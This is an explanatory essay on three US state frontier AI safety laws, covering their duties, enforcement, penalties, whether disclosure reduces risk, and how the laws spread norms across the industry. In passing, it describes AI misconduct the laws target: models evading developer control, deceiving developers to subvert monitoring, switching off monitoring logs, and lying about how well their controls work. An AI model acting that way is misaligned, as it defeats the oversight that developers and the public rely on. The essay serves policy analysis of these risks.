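# How state frontier AI safety laws are meant to reduce risk, and the enforcement they need

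## What the three state laws require and who enforces them

Three US states have frontier AI safety laws, which place duties on the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, was signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 29 September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December 2025, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. All three address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to mass casualties or to more than a billion dollars of property damage. Congress had not passed a comparable law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act, and the Daily Herald reported that he gave this as a reason for states to go ahead.

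The California, New York and Illinois laws share a core template, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. Newsom offered California's law, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature first passed a rather different bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. The governor signed it on 19 December and negotiated an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026; the dates are from the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the original text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Descriptions of RAISE from 2025 are therefore often out of date.

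People who support these laws disagree about their theory of change, the chain of steps by which a law is supposed to reduce harm. A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, asked about this and offered three possible answers. The poster assumed that neither law would do much on its own, but did not consider this a criticism, since starting small is an old political strategy.

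One view is that the laws are symbolic and help build a coalition by supporting politicians who are willing to legislate on AI at all, such as Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, and Alex Bores, who sponsored RAISE in the New York Assembly. Another view is that the laws are good on the margin. The poster compared them to changes in health insurance rules that got gay people real medical care, which would have been worth having even if they had done nothing for same-sex marriage. A third view is that the laws are groundwork, just as a law against murder achieves nothing without police and prisons but is still a necessary part of the system.

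A reply to the post leaned towards the view that the laws are groundwork. Its writer was not sure what the bills' drafters had intended, and had earlier defended SB 1047, a broader Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. In this view, the laws establish what government should regulate (models that need very large amounts of computing) and which harm it should try to prevent (catastrophe), and their benefit comes later, if outside auditors learn to tell a dangerous model from a safe one. How plausible each answer is depends a good deal on what the statutes require companies to do, and published summaries of the statutes contain a surprising number of mistakes.

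### Whom the laws cover

The definitions are almost word for word the same in the Californian statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy), the bill that amended New York's RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) and the Illinois act (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A foundation model is a model with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. It becomes a frontier model when its training takes more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer, so a company cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

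Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties. The Daily Herald described the Illinois act as covering models that generate more than $500 million, which is a much narrower test. It would exempt a company that earns its money from advertising and gives its model away, whereas the statute counts all of the company's revenue. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) wrongly lists a requirement in New York that a model also cost more than $100 million in computing. That test was in the original RAISE bill, as MultiState notes, but is not in the amended text.

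A small company that crosses the computing threshold must still publish a basic report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the civil penalty clause in each of the three statutes covers only large frontier developers, so the acts themselves set no fine for a small developer that breaches these duties.

New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It also exempts Empire AI, a consortium defined elsewhere in state law, and accredited New York universities doing academic research.

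### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or release of one, "will materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to be doing one of the following:

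- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting without such oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition is narrower than the everyday word. It excludes harm that builds up over many small incidents, however large the total. On a plain reading, it also excludes a cyberattack in which a human hacker closely directs the model throughout, because the second item covers only conduct without meaningful oversight. The statutes also exclude risk from information that people can find in much the same form elsewhere, risk from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not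 count as property damage.

Illinois also sets its damage threshold at $1 billion. Any report of a $1 million threshold is wrong, and may come from confusion with the $1 million maximum fine for a first violation.

### The duties

The main duty of a large developer is to write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the company will treat a model's capabilities as potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it applies at that point, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy). The company must also describe how it handles the danger from using a model internally, including the danger that the model gets around human oversight. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes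 a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. New York's wording is a little stricter. It requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" each one.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, and the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how far they involved outside evaluators. A company can meet the duty by putting this information in a system card, a document many companies already publish on how they tested a model. Illinois also requires the summaries in machine-readable form.

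A company must produce that report only when it releases a model to third parties, so a model kept for its own engineers never requires one, however capable it is. But large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a company may choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the office has to agree to it. These summaries stay confidential, so the public learns only what the framework discloses in general terms about unreleased models.

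All frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents. The statutes recognise four kinds:

- theft of model weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to bring such behaviour out and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

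Only the deception clause can apply before anyone has suffered harm.

California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give 72 hours, starting when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, which may be well before it finishes investigating. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours in all three states. The developer must send that urgent notice to an appropriate authority, such as the police, but need not send it to the office that handles AI reports.

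California's law exempts incident reports from the state's public records act. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, must send the legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymized and aggregated information. Officials may also share individual reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing trade secrets and security. The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark Laws for AI Transparency* overstates public access when it says California will disclose severe incidents to the public after companies report them. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions for incident reports.

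The states differ on whistleblower protection. California protects "covered employees", meaning those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish these employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible superior about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk or about a breach of the act, and it may not use a contract to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation, and bring the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted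 the same way without the disclosure.

Illinois copied most of this, though its new section leaves out the rules on fees and proof. The Illinois General Assembly also changed the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation against any employee who discloses a breach in good faith, so protection there extends beyond safety staff. The amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. These bans do not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Without the bans, a company could satisfy the publication duties with claims it knew were untrue. Companies may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national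 security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. From 1 January 2028, every large developer there must hire an independent third party each year to check whether it complies with the act's section on frameworks and reports, and must publish the auditor's report with redactions. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent requirement in California or New York. Accounts that say New York requires even one audit do not match the law as amended. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), New York's legislature passed an audit requirement, but it was dropped during negotiations that industry heavily influenced. New York, like California, still requires a company's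 framework to address third-party assessors, but on its face this obliges the company only to describe its practice, not to hire anyone.

### Each developer writes its own rules

The main enforceable duty is that a large developer must comply with its own framework, and the developer decides what to promise in it. The laws do not set a level of safety that a model must reach, forbid the release of a model above some level of danger, or require an official to approve a release.

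Suppose two companies train equally capable models. One promises in its framework that outside testers will try to break the safeguards before it releases a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The other promises only an internal review. If both release their models after an internal review, only the first has broken the law, although the public faces the same danger from each. A company can also weaken its promises, provided that it publishes the change and a justification in time. The laws probably set some minimum for what a framework must contain. The penalty clauses cover failure to publish "a compliant document", and an attorney general could argue that a framework with two empty sentences on a required topic does not comply. But the statutes give courts little basis for judging whether a framework is adequate.

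The original RAISE bill would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The amended act dropped this prohibition.

California's legislators knew that SB 53 was a mild law. A committee analysis for the State Assembly called it a "very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047. In the act's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care, which comes close to admitting that the act does not itself secure that care. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends the choice, arguing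 that the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow and that mandatory transparency is the right starting point.

### Offices and penalties

California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, collects incident reports and the summaries on internal use. It has no general power to write rules under the act. The Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

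New York gave the work to a new office inside its Department of Financial Services. The office can adopt regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if these would help safety and transparency, so the duties can grow without a new statute. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming the company, its main owners and its contact persons, and pay a share of the department's costs of running the scheme. Without a current statement, they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This requirement resembles a licence, except that the act sets no safety test that a developer must pass to file.

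Illinois has a similar register and similar fees, under the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Developers send incident reports to both the agency and the attorney general. As in New York, the attorney general brings the cases for civil penalties, and the law gives private citizens no right to sue over violations.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The enacted law sets no higher maximum for repeat violations, so the United States Studies Centre's figure of up to $10 million for them has no basis in the text. New York and Illinois allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. None of the statutes explains how to count violations, and the maximums apply to each violation, so they don't limit the total a company might owe. The administering offices in New York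 and Illinois can also fine a developer $1,000 a day for a missing or false disclosure statement, after notice and a hearing. This is the only penalty in the three laws that an office can impose without going to court.

All three state laws allow federal standards to replace some or all of their requirements. If the federal government adopts incident reporting rules at least as strict as the states', the offices in California and New York may let companies follow those instead, though New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, a federal standard can replace the whole act, but only if it also requires comparable independent audits.

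| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 training operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | More than $500 million annual gross revenue, with affiliates | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
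| Frontier AI framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Transparency report | Yes | Yes | Yes, with machine-readable summaries |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency agrees to |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
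| Deadline for imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ban on false statements | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
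| Office that receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; attorney general for incidents |
| Who sues for civil penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit on 1 January 2028 |

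### What is in force

Of the three state laws, only California's is binding as of December 2026. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and all its safety duties now apply. The only part that may not yet be operative is a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute, which first needs money from the state budget.

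New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as codified (New York State Senate, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. Most of Illinois's provisions take effect the same day, but its framework and audit requirements start a year later (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Illinois sets no later date for the transparency report, so that requirement seems to start in 2027, even though a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state does not require until 2028. This gap may matter little, because a company of that size already has to publish a framework under Californian law. California's yearly reports on incidents and on what whistleblowers have told the attorney general also begin on 1 January 2027.

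## The view that the laws reduce risk directly

Some supporters expect the state laws to make a catastrophe less likely now, without waiting for stronger laws. They reason that detailed safety rules for frontier models would soon be out of date, and that the leading companies have already made substantial safety promises. A law that makes those promises public and binding could then produce real safety work without legislators having to design it. John Bailey takes roughly this position in his report for the American Enterprise Institute, which credits mandatory transparency with holding developers to their safety commitments.

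In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview with two legal scholars, Senator Wiener explained how he expected SB 53 to work. His vetoed bill, SB 1047, was a liability bill. It would have required a company to test its models and exposed it to legal action if it did not and something bad happened. SB 53 is a transparency law, and Wiener said "it's not mandating what they have to do". A lab that decided to ignore safety would have to admit this in public. Wiener expected "blowback" against any lab that did so, and thought few or none would. He predicted "pretty good compliance", though he foresaw disputes with companies that redact too much. He also thought the whistleblower section mattered more than people assumed, because existing California law protected employees who reported a violation of the law, while SB 53 also protects those who report a danger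 that breaks no law.

The argument for making AI companies' commitments binding predates SB 53. In a statement from his office on the 2024 veto, Senator Scott Wiener called the large labs' voluntary commitments admirable but "not enforceable". His office's later press release, *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, presents SB 53 as a way to codify the commitments of Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and so create a level playing field. Without a level playing field, a company that spends weeks testing a model loses time to a rival that doesn't. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) contrasts Anthropic, which already published detailed risk assessments, with xAI, which drew criticism for opaque safety testing. If the supporters are right, the law should have its largest effect on the companies that had published the least.

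Governor Newsom made a weaker claim in his signing statement, published in the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). He said that the law balances protecting communities with letting the industry thrive. In the same release, the leaders of the expert group he had appointed said that the act moves California towards the "trust but verify" principles of their report, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). That report is hard to cite in support of a law that relies on transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants stronger regulation, quotes it as finding that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification is necessary. ARI also quotes Newsom as saying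 that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### From a promise to a change in conduct

For a published promise to reduce risk through the law, six things have to happen:

1. The developer writes a specific commitment, for example that outside testers will attack a model's safeguards before release.
2. It publishes the commitment in its frontier AI framework.
3. It becomes liable for breaking the commitment or for misstating whether it has kept it.
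4. If it breaks the commitment, someone finds out.
5. The state acts on what that person found.
6. The developer expects all this and keeps a promise that it would otherwise have broken.

Several leading companies had already taken the first two steps voluntarily, so for them the new element is liability. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) lists failure to publish, false statements about risk and noncompliance with the developer's own framework as grounds for a penalty. The last two can overlap, which makes it harder for a company to hide a broken promise. For example, a company that skips the outside tests it promised has broken its framework, and if it then writes in a transparency report that it followed the framework, it has probably also made an unlawful false statement.

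The law's effect is the product of these links. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that without the law a developer would skip an important safeguard on 100 occasions. A public, binding promise in its framework covers 80 of them. One in five of those breaches would be discovered, which leaves 16. The attorney general would act on half of those, which leaves 8, and the prospect of a penalty would deter the developer in three quarters of those cases. If the developer can tell in advance how each case would turn out, the law prevents 6 of the 100 lapses.

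Larger fines could raise this to 8 at most, since the attorney general would still act in only 8 cases. Doubling the rate of detection would raise it to 12. Detection is the weakest link, and if it stayed at one in five, the law could prevent at most 20 lapses even if every other link were perfect.

This arithmetic covers only the legal threat, and it probably understates the effect of a binding promise. Real developers can't foresee which breaches will come to light, so they may also be careful in cases where nobody would have caught them. A company lawyer who learns that a framework is binding will probably advise the engineers to follow it without first working out the odds of detection. Some engineers will want to follow it anyway, and a legal duty gives them a better argument against a manager in a hurry. These effects are likely to be weakest at companies whose managers care least about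 safety.

The California legislature weakened SB 53 in several ways before passing it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which makes a breach harder to detect. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the requirement that companies publish risk assessments for models used internally.

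### What an incident report would have to set off

Because the developer already knows what happened, an incident report prevents harm only if it leads someone else to act or gets the developer to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done. The legislature wrote in the act's findings that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* similarly credits the act with giving the state the data it needs to address risks as they emerge.

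Suppose a developer reports that its model has been switching off the logs engineers use to monitor it. The report can prevent harm only if an official understands it, which takes technical knowledge and a fairly detailed account. The official may also need to question the developer. Someone must then be able to warn other companies whose models might do the same, or make the developer fix or withdraw the model.

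The statute, in AGORA's copy, provides for little of this. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. It need not cover the cause or the developer's response. The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but the statute does not list other developers among those it may share them with. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, but the incident section does not give the office power to demand one, or to order a developer to repair or withdraw a model. Officials may have emergency powers under other laws, but ARI's complaint that SB 53 lacks any emergency response mechanism is a fair description of the act.

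Another difficulty is that most of the incidents a developer must report involve harm that has already occurred, so a report can only help prevent the next one. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that result in harm. The exception is deception by a model. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the requirement to report it a world first, and gave the example of a developer that, during routine testing, catches a model lying about how well its controls work. The statute excludes tests designed to elicit deception, so that incident would be reportable only if the test had another purpose.

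Even so, officials could do something useful just by reading the reports. If two companies report the same kind of failure, officials will see a pattern that neither company could see alone, and they can tell the federal government. This would need good analysts but no new legal power. A company that has to explain in writing why an event qualifies will also probably investigate it more carefully than one that doesn't have to.

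### A promise can be kept and still be too weak

All of this assumes that the promise is worth keeping, and ARI's main objection to SB 53 is that the act doesn't require companies to make worthwhile promises. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, ARI argues that a company could in effect announce that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. A company could also drop a commitment it no longer wanted by publishing an updated policy.

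Wiener largely conceded the first point in his interview. Alan Rozenshtein asked whether a company could say that it had no policy, and Wiener replied that it could, but that it would have to be open about it. The committee analysis likewise describes a duty to explain "whether and how" developers manage these risks. The enacted text is a little less permissive. It requires a large developer to write a framework and comply with it, and a court might hold that a statement that the developer has no policy is not a framework.

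ARI's second point needs a qualification. The ban on misleading statements probably covers the justification that a developer must publish with any material change, so a company cannot lawfully give a reason it knows to be false. But it can give a true but weak reason, such as a rival's release of a similar model, and no official has to approve it. The 30-day deadline for publishing also seems to run from the date of the change, so the public could learn of a weaker policy only after the company had adopted it.

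ARI overstates its case when it writes that SB 53 does not require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk "in any way". If a company's framework promises a mitigation, the company must carry it out. But the act lacks a duty to mitigate that applies whether or not the company has promised anything. The original RAISE bill had such a duty, and ARI presented it as the better model, but New York later removed it.

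The chain therefore needs another link, the adequacy of the promised safeguards. If only half of the six lapses prevented in the example concerned safeguards that work, the law would have produced three real improvements. Liability may also make the promises worse. A company risks little by making an ambitious, specific pledge that nobody can enforce, but once a breach can lead to a fine, its lawyers have reason to replace "we will" with "we may consider". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* asks whether the transparency reports will "drift toward boilerplate", and the same could happen to the frameworks.

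In ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Iskandar Haykel and Bradford Kimball write that all three leading developers have retreated from their safety promises, or found ways around them, in the past two years. Critics cite Anthropic's revised policy of 2026 as one case. This record suggests that companies will use their freedom to revise their promises. It does not show that liability caused the retreat, because part of that period came before SB 53 took effect.

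### What disclosure laws have done in other fields

Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticizes the theory more broadly. It argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the 2008 crash, environmental impact statements have not halted ecological damage, and nutrition labels have not solved obesity. It concludes that disclosure works only when the law also includes enforcement and performance standards.

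The three examples are weak evidence. The article gives no data for them and judges disclosure by whether it solved the problem completely. Speed limits would fail that test too, since people still die on the roads. The useful comparison is between what companies did under the law and what they would have done without it. Economists have tried to measure that difference in several fields, usually by comparing firms that had to disclose with firms that did not.

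One of the clearer successes is a federal rule from the late 1990s that made US water suppliers produce a yearly report for customers on contaminants and violations. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead's *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008) estimates the rule's effect from records of 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003. It finds that larger utilities, which had to mail the report directly to customers, cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

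Mining provides another example. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd, Liu and colleagues, 2017) compared these owners' mines with mines the rule didn't cover. Safety citations fell by 11 percent, injuries by 13 percent and labour productivity by about 0.9 percent, which suggests that the owners changed how they worked. The safety records were already public elsewhere, so putting them where investors would read them was enough to make a difference.

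The evidence on food labels also counts partly against the Stanford example, because labels can evidently get companies to change their recipes, even without ending obesity. *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin, Shulkin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies and found that labels reduced consumers' energy intake by about 7 percent. In response to labels, manufacturers cut artificial trans fat by about 64 percent and sodium by about 9 percent, but the calories and saturated fat in their products did not change significantly.

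The best-known success story for disclosure has not held up. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998, and Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 percent compared with the rest of California. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the result with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. A very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before grading began, so illness would have fallen there anyway. Applying the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading produced the same apparent effect. Daniel Ho later contributed to the report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models.

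Disclosure can also improve the published numbers more than the conduct behind them. US factories must report their toxic emissions to a public register, the Toxics Release Inventory. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (de Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared these reports with government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always match what the monitors measured. The figures for lead and nitric acid also had a statistical pattern that suggested inaccurate reporting. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler, McClellan and colleagues, 2003) found that public report cards on heart surgery in New York and Pennsylvania led hospitals and surgeons to favour healthier patients, and that sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes.

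In both the water and mining schemes, the reports contained standard measures that readers could compare across firms and years, and they went to people with a reason to care. Much of the information did not depend on the firm's word, because certified laboratories test water and federal inspectors issue mine citations. The firms also had to meet binding safety standards, so disclosure added pressure on top of existing rules. These shared features support the Stanford article's conclusion better than its own examples do.

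SB 53 has few of these features. Frameworks are prose documents that differ between companies, developers mostly assess themselves, and the act sets no safety standard for judging the results. Like the surgeons, a developer that chooses its own tests can favour those its model is likely to do well on. In these respects the act looks more like the emissions register than the water reports.

But the comparison leaves out a legal duty that supporters consider central. A large AI developer must apply any safeguard it publishes in its framework, whereas a food label does not commit a manufacturer to any level of salt. None of these studies tested a law that lets companies write their own binding promises. The studies also measured fairly common events, such as injuries and violations. Catastrophes are hopefully too rare to count, so a future study of SB 53 would have to measure conduct instead,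 such as how often developers complete the tests they promised.

### What supporters say in reply

Supporters can answer that the critics are comparing SB 53 with a law that California could not enact. SB 1047 would have imposed liability, and Newsom vetoed it. Bailey's argument about the speed of change also gives a reason beyond politics, since a legislature that wrote today's tests into law might bind companies to tests that later models make useless. This argument is persuasive against detailed technical rules but less so against a general duty to take reasonable precautions, because the meaning of "reasonable" can change with the technology. The harder problem with a general duty is that a court would have to decide what is reasonable before the industry has settled practices to use for comparison.

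Supporters' main answer to the problem of weak promises is publicity. The EU's AI Act requires companies to give their safety plans to a regulator in private, as Wiener notes in his press release, while SB 53 requires a less detailed version that anyone can read. Outsiders can therefore compare two companies' frameworks and criticise the weaker one. Whether the criticism hurts the company depends on customers, staff and investors. The mining study gives some reason to think that investors react when a safety record is easy to read, but a long framework full of technical thresholds is much harder to read than a count of citations.

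Supporters also expect the law to improve. Tran is too generous in describing the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations as a feedback loop that lets the rules adapt, since they concern only who the law covers and the legislature still has to act on them. But ARI concedes that California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and can probably update a state law when needed. On verification, Newsom has since signed SB 813, which the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney describes as a framework for independent, third-party assessments of AI risks.

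Finally, the law is cheap to follow. As Brookings notes, much of it codifies practices that the major companies already claim to have, so even a small reduction in the chance of a catastrophe could justify the cost. But for the same reason, the law will not change much at those companies while they keep their promises. Its direct effect has to come from companies that had made no such promises, and from times when the others are tempted to break theirs.

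## The view that the laws work by setting norms for the industry

A law can change how companies behave even if the state rarely enforces it, and some supporters of the frontier AI laws count on this. They expect the laws to settle what a serious AI developer normally does, so that publishing a safety framework becomes as routine as publishing accounts. It then matters less whether an attorney general would find out about a broken promise, because companies mostly follow norms for the sake of their staff, customers and investors. Anthropic made a similar argument when it announced how it would comply with SB 53, writing that the law formalises what responsible labs already do, and so "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later".

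### How a norm could work without many fines

A statute puts in writing what a responsible developer does, which helps people outside a company as well as its engineers. Before SB 53, a journalist or investor who asked why a company had no framework could only point to competitors that had published one, but now they can point to a legal duty.

The laws could also give courts a benchmark for reasonable care. In a negligence case, the victim has to show that a company took less care than a reasonable company would have taken. Courts treat the industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable, though they aren't bound by it. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner liable because two of its tugs lacked working radios, although few tug operators then supplied them. Usual practice is hard to prove when companies keep it to themselves. Once every large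 developer has to publish a framework, a victim's lawyer can compare them. Insurers could ask for the same documents before setting a premium, and hospitals could do so before buying access to a model.

The developer could also use the benchmark in its defence, by arguing that it did everything the statute requires. Legislators gave private citizens no right to sue over the safety duties and, as Shaw Local reported, amended SB 315 to clarify that it creates no civil liability. A victim who sues under ordinary negligence law could probably still show a jury the developer's framework, but could not base the claim on the act itself.

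A court would also struggle to find a common practice, because the frameworks differ so much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A judge could conclude from this that developers publish frameworks, but not that they agree on what a good one contains. The use of the laws in court is still a prediction, because SB 53 is less than a year old and negligence cases take years.

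### Why three states may be enough

The three states have about a fifth of the US population, but WTOP reported when Pritzker signed SB 315 that lawmakers estimate they account for roughly 40 percent of the country's AI market. WTOP doesn't give a method for the estimate, but the argument doesn't depend much on the exact figure. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so it would gain almost nothing by writing separate safety frameworks for California and Texas, and Texans can read any framework published online. An article on Mondaq therefore advises companies to build a single compliance programme for all three states and plan for the strictest deadlines. In practice, the 72-hour limit for incident reports could replace California's longer one.

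Other duties may have little effect outside the states that impose them. A company can send its incident reports to an office in California without telling anyone in Texas, and a safety engineer who works in a state without a whistleblower law may have no protection. Requirements spread through the market mainly when a developer has to meet them once for the whole company, so the audits that Illinois requires from 2028 could spread as well.

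OpenAI has openly embraced this process. Mondaq quotes OpenAI calling SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country", and in April 2026 its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that aligned state laws could help create a de facto national direction. OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", in which states pass laws that mirror one another until together they amount to a national standard (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*). Alex Goryachev notes that OpenAI had argued a year earlier that SB 53 would burden developers. The company has since asked California to strengthen the law.

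An endorsement is weak evidence that a law has changed the endorser's conduct. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want identical state laws, because they spare it from stricter or conflicting ones. Lehane warns of "policy creep" and argues that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify the state acts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

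Once companies have organised themselves around a common template, a state that goes further disrupts it. Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI startups called the American Innovators Network, objected to Illinois's audits for this reason, telling legislators that the audits broke with the principle of three states following the same framework, Shaw Local reported. The market can also spread a low standard. In the same article, Jon Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton Accountable AI Lab, asked whether such modest standards might "get locked in as the long-term norm".

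### What developers published to comply

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025 and was the first major developer to present a plan for SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and describes how the company grades a model's capabilities in each area. Anthropic says much of the framework grew out of practices the company had followed for years.

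The law seems to have added a commitment to explain revisions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) compared successive versions of developers' frameworks and found that Anthropic, in its compliance document, promises a changelog with justifications within 30 days of any material update, in almost the same words as the statute. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the portal where it published them, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

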